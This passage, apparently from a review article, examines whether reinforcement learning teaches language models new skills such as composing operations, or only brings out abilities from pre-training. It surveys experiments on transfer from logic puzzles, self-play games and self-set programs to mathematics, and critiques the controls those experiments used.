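The largest model in these experiments has 12 billion parameters, and those trained from scratch are far smaller. A large model's training data shows people combining skills in many ways, so it may rarely know two operations but never use them together, as Qu's Qwen models did. If so, experiments on small models overstate how often reinforcement learning has to teach composition. But large models could have the same difficulty on much harder problems, where they know every technique in a proof but never sample the whole proof.

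Researchers also define the parts of an invented task in advance. A real mathematical problem may have several solutions with different steps, and choosing how to break the problem down may be the hardest part. A model that learns to apply two string functions in order did not have to make that choice.

There is some evidence that the results hold beyond the smallest models. Cheng and colleagues found the same pattern in models with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Abdulsalam and colleagues repeated their central test on Qwen3-4B, this time with a task that involved simplifying Boolean circuits. After GRPO, the model found compressed solutions within 16 attempts that it had rarely produced in 1,024 attempts before. It also used its merged steps with new variables and in a type of simplification that training had never required. But four billion parameters is still small, and nobody outside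 Alibaba knows exactly what Qwen3-4B was pre-trained on, so this test lacks the control over prior knowledge that made the first experiment convincing.

The synthetic experiments refute the claim that reinforcement learning can only bring out solutions a model could already sample. But they can't show how much of a gain on ordinary tests comes from solutions the model couldn't sample before. For Qwen models on MATH-500, the share is probably small, because Qwen2.5-7B already solved 96% of those problems within 256 attempts in Yue and colleagues' tests.

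Qu proposes a way to look for missing composition in natural problems. Researchers would give the base model the first few steps of a verified solution and measure how often it completes the rest. If success jumps after one or two steps, the model could carry out most of the solution but had trouble starting it. But the opening steps of a proof often contain its main idea, so a model that finishes the proof from there may have lacked that idea as well as the ability to put the parts together.

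## Training on puzzles, games or code and testing on mathematics

Several groups have reported that a model gets better at competition mathematics after reinforcement learning on other tasks, such as logic puzzles, card games or small programs. Unlike the invented functions and algebras of the synthetic experiments, mathematics was common in these models' pre-training data. A gain could mean that the model learned something general from the puzzles, or that the puzzles were another way to bring out mathematics it had learned in pre-training.

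### Knights and knaves

Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Logic-RL*, trained an instruction-tuned 7B Qwen2.5 model on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, and knaves, who always lie. In one puzzle, Zoey says that Oliver is not a knight, and Oliver says that he is a knight if and only if Zoey is a knave. If Oliver were a knave, Zoey would be telling the truth and would be a knight. Oliver's statement would then be true, which is impossible for a knave. So Oliver is a knight and Zoey is a knave. The solver has to assume a case, follow it to a contradiction and go back, a routine that is also useful in mathematics.

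The training puzzles had three to seven people. Accuracy on puzzles with eight people rose from 1% to 67%, so the model got better at this type of problem in general. Its scores also rose by 125% on the AIME exams of 2021–2024 and by 38% on the AMC problems of 2022–2023. These are relative gains, so a rise from 4% to 9% would count as 125%. The exams are older than the model, so they may have been in its training data.

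The model's answers grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000 during training, and words such as "verify" became more common. Xie and colleagues believe the model developed abstract problem-solving strategies. But they saw it checking its work and exploring alternatives as early as training step ten, which is very early for it to have learned either from scratch. They didn't try prompting the original model to write longer and more careful answers.

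### Games against itself

In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained models on tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game and Kuhn poker, a simplified poker with a three-card deck. The same model played both sides, and the reward depended only on the game's result. The algorithm compared each result with the recent average for that game and player position, since moving first can be an advantage.

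The table shows average scores on six mathematics tests. For comparison, the researchers also trained each model to imitate 25,000 games won by the larger Qwen3-32B.

| Model | Before | After imitating games | After self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 32.4% | 38.1% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 37.1% | 44.8% | 48.5% |
| OctoThinker-8B | 25.6% | 25.3% | 31.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 18.6% | 20.2% | 20.7% |
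| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 63.0% | 61.1% | 64.4% |

Training on Kuhn poker alone raised Qwen3-4B's score to 42.0%, almost as high as training on all three games together. A game with three cards can contain very little mathematics, so this result resembles the large gains from training on a single mathematics problem.

OctoThinker is a Llama model with additional mid-training, much of it on mathematics. It gained 5.7 points, compared with 2.1 for the ordinary Llama. This fits the view that training on games brings out mathematics learned earlier, although one model was a base model and the other had already learned to follow instructions. Part of OctoThinker's improvement outside mathematics probably came from formatting its answers correctly, because on GPQA-Diamond, a science test with four options per question, it started at 22.1%, below the 25% expected from guessing.

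The researchers also had the model play against an opponent that moved at random, and the model's performance collapsed. They argue that spurious rewards therefore can't explain the gains. But a player's moves still affect the result against a random opponent, so these rewards were not random. A closer control would keep the self-play and decide the winner of each game by a coin toss.

### Programs the model sets for itself

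In *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the model writes its own training problems. It proposes short programs, which a Python interpreter runs, and then has to work out a missing program, input or output. For a program that squares a number and adds one, the model might have to predict the output for 3, find an input that gives 10, or write the program from examples of inputs and outputs. It earns a reward for proposing a problem only if it solves that problem sometimes but not always.

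Training on problems it set itself raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on six mathematics tests from 27.5% to 38.4%, and the same method raised the average of a version specialised for programming from 23.9% to 39.1%. Zhao and colleagues compare these gains of 10.9 and 15.2 points with an average gain of only 0.65 points for six models that other groups had trained on ordinary programming problems. However, four of those six started from Qwen's own instruction-tuned model, which already scored 37.0%, so they had much less room to improve. The other two started from the programming version and gained about four points, still less than the 15.2 points it gained from self-set problems.

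In the same results, a model trained from the Qwen2.5-7B base on 8,500 mathematics problems averaged 38.5%, and one trained from that base on code problems it set itself averaged 38.4%. With Llama 3.1 8B, mathematics problems raised the average from 3.4% to 7.2%, and self-set code problems raised it to 6.8%. The choice of base model mattered far more than whether the training problems were mathematics or code.

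*Where and What to Reward?* (2026) found something similar with ordinary conversation. Training on chat prompts without reference answers brought a model to 79.2% on MATH-500, while RLVR on mathematics brought it to 79.8%. Format explains little of this gain. The share of answers with reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to 20.0%, while the share with correct reasoning in the wrong format fell from 1.8% to 0.8%. The chat rewards were probably informative, because they came from a model that scores replies and may recognise sound reasoning.

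If training on mathematics, code or conversation leads to about the same score, the simplest explanation is that each brings out much the same existing ability. But the content of the training also made a difference. The best model trained on mathematics from the Qwen2.5-7B base, using 57,000 problems, reached 41.6%, while the average rose to just 32.0% when Zhao and colleagues trained only on predicting outputs.

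### Puzzle training with many attempts

In *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary*, Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) object that earlier puzzle experiments mostly measured single attempts, which can't show whether a model solves problems it previously couldn't. They trained an instruction-tuned Olmo 3 7B on four kinds of grid puzzle, with no mathematics problems in their own training. Their main test was OlymMATH-Hard, a set of 100 olympiad-level problems, with 32 attempts at each.

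| Stage | OlymMATH-Hard, pass@32 |
|---|---|
| Starting model | 16% |
| After imitating puzzle solutions by a DeepSeek model | 23% |
| After ordinary reinforcement learning on puzzles | 29% |
| After reinforcement learning with a novelty bonus instead | 36% |

The novelty bonus was an extra reward for correct puzzle solutions that the model from the imitation stage was unlikely to write. The total gain of 20 problems is unlikely to be due to chance. The gains at individual steps are less certain, because a score near 29% on 100 problems has a standard error of about 4.5 points.

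The researchers trained a classifier to label passages in the model's solutions, for example as computing, checking or backtracking. On OlymMATH-Hard, the starting model checked its work an average of 0.1 times per solution. After the imitation stage it did so 4.0 times, although it had imitated only puzzle solutions. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised this to 5.6 but cut backtracking by 80% and tentative guesses by 70%. The novelty bonus brought both back towards their earlier levels.

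This is the best of the puzzle experiments, because it uses a model with open training data, hard problems and more than one attempt at each. But it is hard to tell how much of the improvement came from reinforcement learning. The model learned to check its work by imitating a stronger model, which had presumably trained on a great deal of mathematics. The starting model wrote short solutions and might have solved more problems if prompted to check each step. With only 32 attempts per problem, the test may also have missed some problems that the starting model could already solve.

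### Six domains compared

Most of these experiments train on one domain. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) compared six: mathematics, code, science, logic, simulation (predicting what a program does) and questions about tables. They trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B on 3,000 problems from one domain at a time, then tested every trained model on all six.

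Models improved readily at mathematics, code and science after training in other domains. They improved substantially at logic, simulation and tables only after training on problems from the same domain, though the 32B model also improved modestly at tables after training in other domains. Within mathematics and code, training in other domains helped with easier tests such as MATH-500 but much less with harder ones such as AIME 2024 and LiveCodeBench. Training on a mixture of all six domains worked about as well as training on the target domain alone.

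The researchers suggest that Qwen saw far more mathematics, code and science in pre-training. If reinforcement learning on mathematics teaches general reasoning, it should also help with logic puzzles, which require little factual knowledge. If it mainly brings out existing abilities, it should help only where the model already gained some ability from pre-training. The six-domain pattern looks more like the second case, and it suggests that a model has to learn more from reinforcement learning in domains that were rarer in pre-training.

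Results with many attempts support the same conclusion. After training on the full mixture, the 7B model no longer beat its base model on AIME when each had 64 attempts per problem. On zebra puzzles, where the solver works out who lives in which house from a list of clues, both trained models solved more than their base models even with many attempts. However, the 32B base model never caught up with its trained version on AIME, so the results don't divide neatly between familiar and unfamiliar domains.

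*When Domains Interact* (2026) similarly reports that accuracy on its logic test reached about 97% only after training on logic problems. After training on other domains, accuracy mostly levelled off near 30%. The paper also suggests that pre-training contained too few logic problems.

Neither project measured how common the domains were in pre-training, and the answer format could also explain the results. Cheng, Hao and colleagues report that two 7B models trained mainly on mathematics scored 1.0% and 0.6% on zebra puzzles, compared with 39.4% for their own model. The marking gives partial credit. If the test puzzles have ten to fifteen positions, like the training puzzles, filling in the grid at random would place about 7% to 10% of the items correctly. Scores of 1% or less suggest that the marking program couldn't read most of the answers or that the answers were cut off. Training on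 zebra puzzles would fix these problems, but training on mathematics might not.

The researchers tried to limit such effects by training until scores levelled off and using the same general prompt throughout. But these precautions mainly ensure that a model has learned the format of its own training domain. Rescoring the answers with a program that is less strict about format would show how much of the gap remains.

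Other results fit the theory less well. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) found that training on mathematics helped in many other domains, but that training in other domains helped little with mathematics. Its figures are guaranteed minimum accuracies for compressed models, which may explain part of the difference.

*Transferability for General Reasoning* (2026) compared the directions in which training on different domains pushes a model's parameters. It measured how closely they agreed by their cosine, which is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones. Nearly all pairs of domains had cosines between −0.15 and 0.15, and mathematics and code had slightly negative cosines with most other domains and with each other. If all these domains trained one shared reasoning skill, the directions would probably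 agree more closely.

### Reinforcement learning compared with imitation

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, examined the reverse, how training on mathematics affects performance on other tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B on about 47,000 mathematics problems, once using GRPO with a reward for correct answers and once using supervised fine-tuning on Qwen3-32B's solutions to the same problems.

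| Test | Before | After imitation | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 60.4% | 85.0% | 87.8% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 42.6% | 55.9% | 57.7% |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7% | 21.9% | 40.6% |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7% | 68.6% | 65.4% |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2% | 42.3% | 70.0% |
| CoQA (questions in conversation) | 10.0% | 1.7% | 28.2% |

Reinforcement learning and imitation improved the model's mathematics by a similar amount, but imitation made it much worse at other tasks. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning changed the model less. On IFEval prompts, the trained model's token probabilities differed from the original's by a KL divergence of 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 after imitating solutions that Qwen3-32B had written without its long thinking mode.

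The model's IFEval score barely changed after reinforcement learning on mathematics, which shows that the model retained its ability to follow instructions but isn't evidence that the training improved it. The programming score rose by 10.9 points, which is a more plausible case of transfer.

Huan and colleagues summarise transfer with an index, which is the average relative gain on other tests divided by the average relative gain in mathematics, times 100. The index for other reasoning tests is about 80, but it would be about 15 without ACPBench, a planning test. The ACPBench score rose by more than 500% in relative terms, while scores on the other three tests rose by between 7% and 37%. Imitation raised the ACPBench score just as much, so the starting score of 10.7% may mostly reflect unreadable answers.

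The researchers also tested more than 20 existing models and found that those trained with reinforcement learning consistently kept or gained more performance outside mathematics. But *Breaking Barriers* (2025) reports losses outside the training domain. After 100 steps of reinforcement learning on mathematics, its model gained 1.7 points on mathematics and lost 0.3 on other tasks, and the gap widened with further training.

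*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B and Google's Gemma 3 12B, using data from Huan's team. Reinforcement learning improved mathematics in both models. On many other tasks, one model improved and the other got worse, although both had trained on the same problems. Imitation hurt Gemma on every test outside mathematics but helped Qwen on some, perhaps because a Qwen model had written the solutions. So whether mathematics training helps on other tasks depends on the model as well as the training method.

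### Which controls the experiments used

The table applies the same five checks to the main claims. "No" means that the researchers report no such test.

| Claim | Non-Qwen model | Fresh test | Best prompt for the base model | Random rewards | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xie and colleagues, puzzles to mathematics | No | No | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues, games to mathematics | Llama +2.1, OctoThinker +5.7 | AIME 2025, new to Llama but perhaps not to Qwen3 | Worked examples on some tests | No, only random opponents | No |
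| Zhao and colleagues, programs to mathematics | Llama +3.4 | AIME 2025, two or three more problems solved | No | No | No |
| Maniparambil and colleagues, puzzles to mathematics | Olmo 3 | Partly, with generated problems | No | No | Up to 32 |
| Cheng, Hao and colleagues, six domains | No | New zebra puzzles | No | No | Only for the mixture |
| Huan and colleagues, mathematics to other tasks | Only in the survey of existing models | No | No | No | No |
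| Cheng, Huang and colleagues, mathematics to other tasks | Gemma, often the opposite result | Generated planning puzzles | No | No | Up to 1,024 |

None of the experiments compared their results against training with random rewards, so they can't show that a gain in mathematics after training on puzzles came from rewarding correct solutions. Almost none tested a better prompt without training, which might match a gain of ten points on a Qwen model.

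Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that training usually raised the score with one attempt per problem but lowered it with 1,024, especially in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning puzzle that Qwen3-14B rarely solved, training on mathematics raised the score from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% with 1,024. This is good evidence that training in one domain can extend the range of problems a model solves in another, at least within 1,024 attempts.

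### How a general habit could carry over

Transfer from puzzles to mathematics may be real even though these controls weren't run. Solving a logic puzzle and solving an equation both benefit from breaking a problem into cases, checking results and abandoning approaches that fail. A model could strengthen such habits on puzzles, where rewards are plentiful, and then use them in mathematics.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues describe how this could work in a simplified model that first chooses a strategy and then carries it out. With two strategies and one training problem, the rule is:

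new odds on the test problem = old odds × (change in odds on the training problem)^c

The exponent c measures how similar the two problems look to the model. Suppose the model checks its work on 20% of mathematics problems, or odds of 1 to 4. If training on puzzles multiplies the odds of checking by nine and c is 0.5, the odds in mathematics triple (9^0.5 = 3) to 3 to 4, so the model checks its work 43% of the time. If c is zero, nothing carries over. The rule also predicts that training can do harm by strengthening a strategy that is wrong for the test problem.

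There is some direct evidence that habits spread from games to mathematics. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 label 290 games and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, the model divided problems into cases in 72% of games and 71% of mathematics solutions, and it calculated expected values in 78% of games and 28% of solutions. The similar rates of dividing problems into cases don't show that the habit came from the games, because the mathematics in pre-training data also contains many arguments by cases. The model also didn't always use these methods correctly. In one solution that the paper gives as an example of expected-value reasoning, it multiplies averages as if the numbers in a random ordering were independent, which they are not.

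A failed run gives clearer evidence that training on games changed how the model approached mathematics. When the researchers removed the separate averages for each player, the model stopped writing out its reasoning during games, and its average score on mathematics then fell from 35% to 12%.

Training on puzzles may only make a model use a habit it already had, such as checking its work, more often, and that habit can carry over to mathematics. Cheng, Huang and colleagues found that 12.7% of the trained Qwen model's answers used an approach absent from 16 answers by the base model to the same question. But an approach the base model uses 5% of the time has a 44% chance of not appearing in 16 samples. A second set of 16 base-model answers would also contain some approaches absent from the first, and the 12.7% needs to be compared with the share of answers in that second set that use them.

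Researchers could get more convincing evidence by directly changing the habit of checking. They could train three versions of an open model on puzzles, rewarding one for correct answers, one by coin toss, and one only for correct answers that contain no checking or backtracking. They would then test all three on newly written mathematics problems, alongside the base model prompted to check its work. If only the first version improved, and it clearly beat the prompted base model, the habit of checking would be the likely cause. If it also solved problems that the prompted base model failed in 1,024 attempts, there would be a strong case that the training had taught it something new.

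Training on mathematics with the same set-up would show how much the choice of domain matters. *GlyphBench* (2026) uses this kind of design, comparing a model trained on games with models trained on 100 mathematics problems or on code, all tested on the same new reasoning problems. *Stratagem* (2026) instead added a separate reward to game training for reasoning that doesn't depend on the game's rules, and reported particularly strong gains in competition mathematics.

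### Narrow training and broad competence

These experiments show that training on a few thousand puzzles, or on three simple games, can raise a model's scores across much of mathematics and science. The breadth of these gains probably comes largely from pre-training, which had already covered those subjects. The narrow training seems to change how reliably the model uses what it knows. It may help less in subjects that pre-training barely covered, as the results on logic and simulation suggest.

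Users may care little whether training taught a model a new ability or made it more consistent at using one it already had. Qwen3-14B solved 40.6% of LiveCodeBench problems after training only on mathematics, up from 29.7%, and the additional programs work in either case. The choice of training problems in one subject can also affect performance in another, which tests in the first subject alone would miss. When Cheng, Hao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on harder mathematics problems instead of a mixture of easy and hard ones, it scored 2.8 points higher on MATH-500 but 9.2 points lower on HumanEval, a test of basic programming.
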